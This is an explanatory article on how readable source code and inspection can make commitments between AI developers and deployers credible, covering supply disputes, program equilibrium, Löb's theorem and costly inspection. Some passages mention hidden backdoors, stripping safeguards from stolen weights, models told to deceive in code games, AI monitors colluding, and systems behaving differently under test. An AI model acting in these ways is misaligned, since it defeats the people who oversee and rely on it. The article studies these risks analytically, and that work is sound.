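# Source code transparency as a basis for credible commitment between AI developers and deployers

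## The developer, the deployer and the parts of an AI system

Source code transparency, as a basis for commitment, means letting another party read how a system works so that the party has reason to believe a promise about it. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. In the AI industry, these promises are made between a developer, the organisation that trains and supplies an AI model, and a deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. The idea draws on game theory, where researchers study program equilibrium (a stable outcome among players who submit programs that can read one another), and on computer security, where engineers have long looked for ways to prove to a remote party which software a machine is running. The idea is harder to apply to AI because a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data, and much less from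 code that programmers wrote.

### One supply contract, and what each side fears

OpenAI supplied models to Cursor, an AI coding editor, for nearly four years. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, and the purchase closed in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. By OpenAI's account, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI used a right in Cursor's contract to cancel within a limited period after a change of control. It proposed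 12 November as the shutoff date and withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor.

When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it instead of cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the Cursor editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams and said the deal puts stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

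A deployer's most obvious fear is that the developer will withdraw a model. Cursor had about two and a half months' warning of a withdrawal. According to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), published by Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x series with less than a week's notice. News had just emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Sometimes the developer is forced to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),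 the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer at once.

Lock-in makes withdrawal more expensive. A deployer that has written its instructions, tests and product around one model has to redo much of that work to move to another. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching cloud providers help a customer that wants to leave, but not one whose provider ends the service.

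Even if a service keeps running, the developer might change the model without telling the deployer, so that a product that passed its tests in March behaves differently in April. Or the model might contain hidden behaviour from the start, such as a backdoor that activates only when a secret trigger appears in the input. Most deployers would struggle to notice either problem because they have only black-box access, meaning that they can send queries and read the answers. White-box access, which would let them examine the model's internals, is rare for the leading commercial models. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers, reports that the average score in Stanford University's yearly index of how much model developers disclose fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and that many companies still do not publish basic facts such as a model's size.

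The developer also fears that the deployer or its customers will misuse the model, for example by training a competing model on its outputs, or will remove its safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch. No tester found a method that broadly defeated them, but Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance is not currently possible. A developer whose safeguards may be imperfect has to care whether the deployer screens its users and leaves the protections switched on. Limits on use were also at issue in the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic over Claude. The developer's gravest fear is theft of the weights, the learned numbers that determine most of a model's behaviour. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train its refusals away, and the developer cannot recall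 the copy.

How much each party has to fear depends on who runs the hardware. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that Apple's next generation of models will be based on Google's Gemini models, while Apple's AI features will continue to run on Apple's devices and its Private Cloud Compute servers. A deployer that runs a supplied model on its own hardware has less reason to fear a sudden shutoff, but the developer has more reason to worry about the security of the weights.

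### Promises, signals and commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a central idea in the theory of bargaining. He observed that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom of action, because others no longer have to guess at its intentions. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it because the party cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so.

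Suppose a developer that weighs only money promises not to alter a model without notice. Breaking the promise is too costly if *pL* > *g*, where *g* is what the developer would gain, *p* is the chance that the deployer finds out, and *L* is what the developer would lose if that happened. If a quiet change would save $2 million and discovery would cost a $10 million contract, the promise is believable only if the chance of discovery is above one in five. A promise alone does little to change *g*, *p* or *L*. Inspection raises *p*, and in the best case it shows that the developer has no way to make the change.

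Costly signals are a related idea. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. It lists four kinds. Tying hands means making a public pledge before an audience that will punish the sender for breaking it. Sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities, are incurred at the start. Installment costs, such as continuing verification, are incurred later. Reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, are incurred at the start but can be earned back over time.

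Some of these come close to commitment. Tying hands does so by raising *L*. A developer that has sunk $50 million into a test laboratory has given the deployer evidence that it takes testing seriously today, but the money is gone whether or not it ships an untested model next year. The expense therefore doesn't affect the comparison between *pL* and *g*, and it doesn't limit what the developer does later. Plain announcements are weaker still. For example, OpenAI was free to drop its shutoff date for Cursor, and did.

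The best measurement of how far outsiders can rely on bare promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came out highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the commitment to secure model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9% for weight security, a figure that the company scores it lists cannot produce.)

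A zero here means that the search found too little public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, not that the company had broken it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, and a company may have excellent security and good reasons for saying little about it. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models of that kind. Two researchers scored each item independently and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the items, largely because the commitments were so vague. The result still weakens the case for relying on bare promises. On nearly half of the items, someone relying on what the companies had published could not tell whether a promise had been kept, and nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor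 the commitments, so *p* in the inequality was low.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that AI companies were adopting ethics principles that were not binding and that outsiders could rarely check. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. It grouped the means of checking these claims into institutional ones (such as outside audits), software ones (such as audit trails) and hardware ones (such as secure processors). The standard was deliberately looser than mathematical proof, so evidence could make a claim more or less likely without settling it. The paper also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still need to help align developers' incentives with the public interest.

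### The parts of an AI system

Anyone checking a claim about an AI system first needs to know which part of the system the claim concerns. Smith and Luka distinguish the model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, from the system, the whole application around it.

When a programmer using a coding editor asks for a function that sorts a list, the editor places a system prompt in front of the request. The system prompt contains standing instructions that set the model's role and rules for that session. Filters, which are separate programs or smaller models, control which requests reach the model and which answers reach the user. The serving stack is the software and settings around the weights that turn a request into an answer. It controls which version of the model responds, how much text the model can take in and how random its choice of words is. The weights determine most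 of the answer's content. Months earlier, the training data determined what the model could learn, and the training code determined how it learned, including the structure of the network and the measure of success it was trained to improve.

A change to almost any of these parts can alter the system's behaviour, even if the rest stay the same. With a new system prompt, the same weights may produce a refusal to a request that the system accepted the day before. In a typical supply contract, neither party sees the whole system, because the developer holds the weights and most of the serving stack, the deployer writes a system prompt, and either may add filters.

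The phrase "open source" blurs these distinctions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training code and data. An open-source model, in the full sense, also comes with the code used to train and run it, under a licence that lets others study, change and share them. People disagree about how much of the training data must be included. Downloadable weights largely remove the fear that the developer will withdraw the model, since a deployer can keep its copy for good, but they don't show how the developer made it. A deployer given only the training code can see how the model was trained but not what it learned.

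### When inspection can support a commitment

Inspection can shift trust from a person to a checking mechanism and its surroundings. For example, a teenager promises not to use a games console until the exams are over, and locks it in a safe with a timer. A parent who has tested the lock no longer has to rely on the teenager's willpower, but still has to trust the safe and assume that locking up the console prevents gaming. That assumption is false if a friend nearby owns the same console. Even so, a sturdy lock is easier to trust than the teenager's willpower. The parent could instead install an app that sends an alert whenever the console starts. This would detect a breach but not prevent it, so its value would depend on what the parent could do in response.

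For inspection of an AI system to support a commitment in this way, five conditions have to hold.

1. The disclosed material is complete. A strong door is no use on a safe with a loose back panel. A deployer that has read the serving code but not the developer's filters or standing instructions has tested only the door.
2. A reader can tell what it does. For ordinary software, the reader can compare the code with a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Weights are billions of numbers without commentary, and reading them is far harder.
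3. It is what runs. Testing the safe in the shop proves nothing about the one in the bedroom. Two parties can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, to confirm that they hold the same file. A remote server could still load a different one, which is the gap that attestation, a signed statement by hardware about the software it has loaded, is meant to close.
4. It stays in place. A developer can replace on Tuesday the model that a deployer inspected on Monday. Ownership can change too, as it did at Cursor.
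5. The promise cannot be broken by other means. This is the friend's console.

Reading code does least to satisfy the fifth condition. OpenAI was concerned in part about what SpaceX might do with the outputs of OpenAI's models. Once an answer has left the system, a rival can train on it using machines that no inspection of the editor would cover. Reading every line of Anthropic's software would not have warned its customers in June 2026 of the government's order.

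The first condition is hard to meet for a different reason. Brundage, the 2020 report's lead author, later argued that the White House commitments had not achieved credibility. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives one reason credibility is hard to supply: the information that would convince an outsider may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Weights are the extreme case, because a deployer that receives a full copy to examine also has everything a thief would want.

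## Why readable code can make a promise believable

A small game shows what readable code can add to a promise. A deployer decides whether to adopt a developer's system. If it does, the developer either honours the terms it advertised or exploits the deployer, for example by quietly switching to a cheaper model. The table gives the value of each outcome to each party.

| Outcome | Deployer | Developer |
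|---|---|---|
| Deployer does not adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer adopts, developer honours | 3 | 2 |
| Deployer adopts, developer exploits | −4 | 4 |

Once the deployer has adopted the system, the developer gets 4 by exploiting the deployer and only 2 by honouring its promise, so a developer that cares only about its payoff exploits. The deployer can foresee this and declines to adopt. Both end up with 0, although both would prefer adoption with the promise kept, which gives the deployer 3 and the developer 2. A verbal assurance doesn't help, because a developer that planned to exploit would give the same one. Adoption is worth the risk only if the deployer thinks the chance of honest behaviour is above four in seven, or about 57%.

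Suppose instead that the developer writes its choice into a program that it cannot change later, and that the deployer reads the program before deciding. The deployer adopts if the program honours the terms and declines if it doesn't. The developer therefore gets 2 if its program honours the terms and 0 if it doesn't, so it writes one that does, and the outcome is (3, 2). As in Schelling's account of commitment, the developer gains by giving up an option. This assumes that the deployer understands the program and that the developer runs the same program it shows.

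### Programs that read each other

Only the developer can cheat in this game, but in practice a deployer can too, for instance by training a rival model on the outputs it buys. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation where both sides are tempted to cheat. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

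Readable programs change this result. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard, but the formal definition comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the others and then outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. The submitted programs *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ form a program equilibrium if no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own program. Formally, *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ′, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ) for every player *i* and every alternative program *p*ᵢ′, where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff.

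For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player has a reason to switch, so they cooperate even without a court or a later round in which to punish cheating.

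The same method works in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's more general program lists an agreed action for each player, plus a punishment the others will carry out if that player's program differs from the agreed text. He proved that such programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked against it.

This result also covers some poor bargains. In the trust game, either side can hold the other to 0, so readable programs can support the (3, 2) outcome, but they can also support a deal in which the developer's program openly exploits the deployer at random, just under three times in seven. The deployer can see these terms in the code and still gains by adopting, but only very slightly, while the developer earns nearly 2.86.

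Comparing texts is also a poor test, because one extra space or renamed variable makes two programs different, and both players then defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run the other program to see what it does, and so respond identically to any two programs that behave the same. Two programs that simply run each other would never finish, so the designer has to break the loop, for example by having each program cooperate outright with some small probability. A developer and a deployer will almost never use identical code, so they need a test based on behaviour.

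### DupocBot and the self-fulfilling proof

Another way to test behaviour is to look for a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), a program that later work calls DupocBot. DupocBot receives the other program's source code and searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It needs a limit and a default because no method can determine what every possible program will do (a consequence of Rice's theorem).

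DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other side will, so nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. A deployer in the trust game could follow the same policy by accepting a system only after proving that the system honours its terms, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. The reasoning looks endless because each proof seems to depend on the other, and an endless proof cannot fit into *k* characters. When Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both copies would fail to find a proof and defect.

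The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true". According to the theorem, it can then prove X itself. Here X is the statement that both copies cooperate. The condition holds because of how the programs work: if a short proof of X exists, both searches find it and both copies cooperate. The rest of the argument goes like this:

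1. Construct a sentence S that reads: "If S is provable, then both copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both copies cooperate, the copies find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, both copies cooperate.
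4. Step 3 has just established the very sentence that S consists of. S is therefore proved.
5. Since S is provable, both copies cooperate.

The self-referential sentence replaces the endless chain. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so the whole argument fits within *k* characters when *k* is large. The argument also works with some randomness. If each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1.

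Löb's theorem can also produce defection. CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates. Two copies of it still defect against each other if the proof-length limit *k* is large enough, because the statement "both copies defect" is self-fulfilling and the copies can prove it. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if the limit is ten characters, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

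Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither knows enough about the other to predict bad behaviour. If they become transparent to each other, they may reason their way into conflict. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt a DUPOC-like policy, of cooperating once they know that the other side will, before revealing their inner workings. They also drafted a "cooperative affidavit", in which two such institutions inspect each other's policies and personnel and then sign a prediction that both will cooperate. The affidavit enforces nothing, and its circular argument works only because each institution already has a policy of cooperating when it expects cooperation. This proposal is much more speculative than the theorems, since staff can ignore a policy in a way that a program cannot ignore its code.

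DupocBot's policy also rewards code that others can check. If a developer's system behaves well but its code is too tangled for anyone to prove that it does, DupocBot treats it like a dishonest one. The developer can also save the reader a great deal of work. A blind search through possible proofs takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but the program finishes in a fraction of a second if the right proof comes first in the search.

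This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilds the theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean rejects faulty proofs, but a sceptical reader would still want to check the ten basic definitions that the researchers added to an existing library of mathematical logic.

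Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CUPOD, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Critch and colleagues expected DupocBot to defect and CUPOD to cooperate, but they couldn't prove this from the symmetry because the two words might play different roles inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system in which swapping the two words throughout a valid proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, while CUPOD, the more trusting program, cooperates and gets the worse outcome. This holds for every value of *k*.

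They also refuted an answer that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. Critch and colleagues had written a program that defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, the other side will defect", and had said that it cooperates with a partner that always cooperates. Since this partner never defects, the sentence is true only if the program does not cooperate. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof and defects against a harmless partner. The program is only a few lines long, yet the experts who wrote it misjudged what it would do.

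### How much each side has to see

Few companies show each other all their code. A deployer may know a system only through tests, or may know little more than its model family. To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program probabilities for which program it was facing, instead of the other program's code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would be willing to cooperate with.

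The experiment used the prisoner's dilemma and a library of eight programs, including DupocBot and CUPOD. Full transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The game had fully cooperative equilibria, but it also had one with mutual defection and another in which both players cooperated 11 times out of 18. In simulations where higher-scoring programs spread, every population tested ended in full cooperation.

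Cooperation appeared suddenly at partial transparency. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the information was about the programs' text instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

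These thresholds are weak evidence about real contracts because they come from eight tiny programs that both players know in advance. The outcomes of a few pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

A more general theorem from the same work assumes that each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other player observes. The equilibrium outcomes, leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random, are then exactly those of the original game without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Disclosure helps a deployer only if cheating would change something the deployer can see. Black-box testing can fail to meet this condition.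 If a deployer sees only how a system answers a set of test questions, the developer can make it behave differently on every other input.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about too much cooperation. Some safety methods use AI systems to check one another, and systems that can read each other well might collude against the people who rely on those checks.

### When inspection makes mistakes

Even a deployer that can read the code will sometimes misjudge it. Suppose that in the trust game an inspection returns either a pass or a fail, and that honest code fails 10% of the time. If the deployer adopts only after a pass, a developer that honours its terms earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. A developer that exploits earns 4 whenever its code slips through. If the inspection catches a share *d* of exploiting code, honouring pays at least as well when

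1.8 ≥ 4(1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 0.55.

An inspection that misses almost half of all exploiting code would therefore be good enough, provided that the deployer sticks to its rule.

But a deployer that is sure the developer honours its terms would treat a failed report as a false alarm. It would adopt anyway, because adopting is worth 3 and declining is worth 0. The developer, realising that the report makes no difference, would exploit. The deployer would foresee this too and decline from the start, which brings both back to (0, 0).

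*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found the same problem in a broad class of games where one side moves first. The advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight noise. Taken at face value, this result would seriously weaken the case for code inspection, because no real inspection is perfect.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on each player choosing one course of action with certainty. If players can randomise, the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. The trust game has one too. Say that the inspection catches 90% of exploiting code and still fails 10% of honest code. In the mixed equilibrium the developer exploits one time in 13, or 7.7% of the time. The deployer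 always adopts after a pass, and also adopts after 41% of failed reports. Neither can do better by changing course. After a failed report, the deployer's expected gain from overriding a false alarm exactly balances its expected loss from letting in a cheat. The developer, for its part, earns 1.88 on average whether it honours or exploits. The deployer averages 2.46.

Better inspections bring this equilibrium closer to the ideal. If both error rates fall to 1%, the developer exploits only about 0.75% of the time, and the payoffs rise to about 2.95 and 1.99. The equilibrium with no adoption still exists, so a deployer and developer that expect the worst of each other can remain stuck there.

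The experimental evidence is also against the pessimistic reading. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

### When inspection costs money

Suppose that inspection is perfect but costs the deployer 0.3. If the developer always honoured its terms, the deployer would save the money and adopt without inspecting. If the deployer never inspected, the developer would exploit. In the equilibrium with adoption, therefore, both sides randomise. Let *x* be the probability that the developer exploits.

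- Adopting blindly earns the deployer 3(1 − *x*) − 4*x*.
- Inspecting first earns it 3(1 − *x*) − 0.3, because it declines whenever it finds exploiting code.

The deployer does equally well by inspecting or not inspecting when 4*x* = 0.3, where *x* is the chance that the developer exploits, so the developer exploits 7.5% of the time. The developer gets 2 if it honours its promise. If it exploits, it gets on average 4 times the chance that the deployer doesn't inspect. These payoffs are equal when the deployer inspects half the time. The deployer then averages 2.475 and the developer 2, which is far better for both than no adoption.

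If inspection became ten times cheaper, deployers in this equilibrium would still inspect half the time, because that rate depends only on what the developer stands to gain and lose. The rate of cheating would fall from 7.5% to 0.75%. The condition *pL* > *g* from the discussion of credible promises gives the same inspection rate, since the developer gains 2 by cheating and loses 4 if caught, so the chance of detection has to be one half. Adding a contractual fine of 4 for a developer caught cheating would cut the necessary inspection rate to one quarter.

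*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that this pattern holds for such games in general, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium jumps. In its main example, which is close to the one here, a client with $100,000 in savings considers using an AI assistant from a company that could have instructed it to steal the money. The client can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the assistant's code. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and the client pays for the test five times out of six. On average, the client ends up $16,250 better off than if the client had walked away, and the company ends up $25,000 better off. The calculation assumes that the AI cannot tell when it is being tested, or at least cannot act on that knowledge.

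Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reached a similarly hopeful result for contests in which the second mover can spend resources to observe the first mover's action more precisely. These contests have an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

A binding procurement rule can improve on the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the deployer must inspect every system and may adopt only those that pass. The developer then cannot break its terms undetected, so it always honours them. Inspecting every time lowers the deployer's payoff by 0.3, but it still gets 2.7, compared with 2.475 when it was free to skip inspections. The same kind of rule also solves the problem in the noisy case, because it stops the deployer from explaining away a failed report. With the 90% accurate inspection described above, the deployer would get 2.7 instead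 of 2.46, although it would have to turn away one honest system in ten.

The developer has to know about the rule and believe that the deployer cannot waive it, so the deployer needs to be transparent about its decision procedure, as in a program equilibrium. Contracts already work this way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment because each party's promise to honour it depends on the other's. It gives shops' promises to match competitors' prices as another example.

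Another solution is a shared inspector. Ten deployers considering the same system could jointly pay for one inspection in advance and all receive the report. Each would pay 0.03, none would be tempted to skip the inspection, and each would end up with 2.97. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a subsidy more than covers the cost of inspecting, the inspecting side always inspects, and the game becomes one of pure commitment. However, the deployers would depend on the shared inspector's honesty, and some might try to read the report without paying.

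Kovařík and colleagues give examples of games where inspection harms both sides, because cooperation depends on the inspected party keeping something private. They assume that an inspection reveals what the other side will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the inspected side randomise in ways that the inspector cannot predict. Cooperation can survive if inspection takes few enough resources, but in some games cooperation is unstable. If the inspected side randomises too much, the other side begins to inspect every time, and cooperation gradually breaks down until both opt out.

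### Tests with real programs and language models

Early attempts to play these games with real programs went badly. In 2013 the web forum LessWrong hosted a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each submitted program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random; attempts to analyse arbitrary code had failed too often to be worthwhile. A tournament the following year gave entrants a safe built-in way to run the opponent's program.

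Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the source code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% accuracy on the original code, 88.0% after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2% after they scrambled every name. Reasoning step by step helped the other models a great deal. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

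Newer models would probably do better, but the test was also easier than a real inspection because the programmers hadn't tried to fool a reader, as a dishonest developer would. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 55% detection rate in the trust game, because they measure overall accuracy, which counts false alarms as well as missed cheats.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can pick up coins at the other's expense. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each model wrote a program, which then played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each model could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, others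 to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

The deceptive models tried to mislead their opponents but did little better than them. The cooperative models lost a moderate number of points to exploitation by the other two groups. In a simulation of competition over many generations based on these results, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive models were both stable.

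The programs read their opponent's code mostly at the first stage. The models kept adapting to what they had seen at earlier stages, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules that repay cooperation with cooperation. This makes sense when players meet repeatedly. A deployer about to sign its first contract with a developer has no such history, so it has more to gain from reading the code.

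In these experiments, the models wrote programs that the other side could read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, chose a similar design because other agents cannot understand the numbers inside a neural network. They had language models write each agent's strategy as source code and revise it in response to the other agent's code. A readable program can bind an agent while the program makes the decisions, but it does not limit the model that wrote it, which could write a different program next time.

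Glass replaced the programs with plain English. In the open-strategy dictator game, one player, the dictator, either shares a sum of 60 equally or takes all of it. Each player submits a short document describing how it decides, and a language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's rule. Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with players that would share with it, won with 59.06 points. An unconditional sharer scored 48.08 and an unconditional taker 40.43.

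Conditional cooperation did well partly because receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one. Glass assumed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, which produced this ratio. Two of the top three strategies rewarded cooperation but still punished each other, because they had different rules for treating players who share with everyone.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same pairings and agreed with the first in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases, disagreeing only on borderline ones. But the judges could agree even where the documents didn't settle the decision. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule "share if the other would share with me" allows both players to share or both to take. DupocBot faces a similar circularity, which Löb's theorem resolves. In Glass's game, the judge resolved Mirror's case by assuming that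 whoever wrote such a rule meant to cooperate. A developer and a deployer that relied on prose terms of this kind would depend on the judge making the same generous assumption.

The judge also carries out each document exactly as written, so a player cannot publish one strategy and follow another. Glass points out that outside the game, people have to investigate an AI system to learn its strategy, and the system may be optimising for how it appears when tested.

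## What a reader can establish from ordinary program code

The ordinary code around the model, such as the serving code, filters, logging and access rules, is the easiest part of an AI system to examine. Suppose a developer promises never to store the prompts that a deployer's users send, and hands over the few thousand lines of code that handle them. The deployer can read the code, test it, run analysis tools on it or ask for a mathematical proof. All four methods are subject to a limit that logicians found in the middle of the last century, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave as promised.

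### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly tell a deployer, for every program, whether that program ever stores a prompt. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text, so a tool can easily report whether a program contains the word "store".

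The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936.

1. Suppose a tool H could always tell whether a program eventually stops on a given input.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever".
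3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the reverse, so H is wrong. H therefore cannot exist.
4. Now suppose a tool S could always tell whether a program ever stores a prompt. Take any program P and input *x*, and write a new program that first runs P on *x* in a sealed simulation, where P can't store anything, and then stores a prompt.
5. The new program stores a prompt exactly when P stops on *x*. S would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

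Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle work through every state a machine can be in. This is impractical because a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states.

The theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". A deployer that follows DupocBot's policy can refuse any code for which its tool returns "don't know". Some programming languages make a clear answer much more likely. Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules, has no loops, so every rule finishes running, and tools can answer questions about Cedar rules that no tool could answer for programs in general.

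*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes an approach from the 1990s in which a programmer attaches a formal proof that a program meets a requirement, and the recipient's computer checks the proof. This saves the recipient from having to work out why the code is correct, which the programmer already knows. The checking program can be very simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

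### Reading, testing and static analysis

Human review is the most familiar method and, on its own, the weakest. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the average reviewer found a little over two. More experienced reviewers did not reliably do better, and reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

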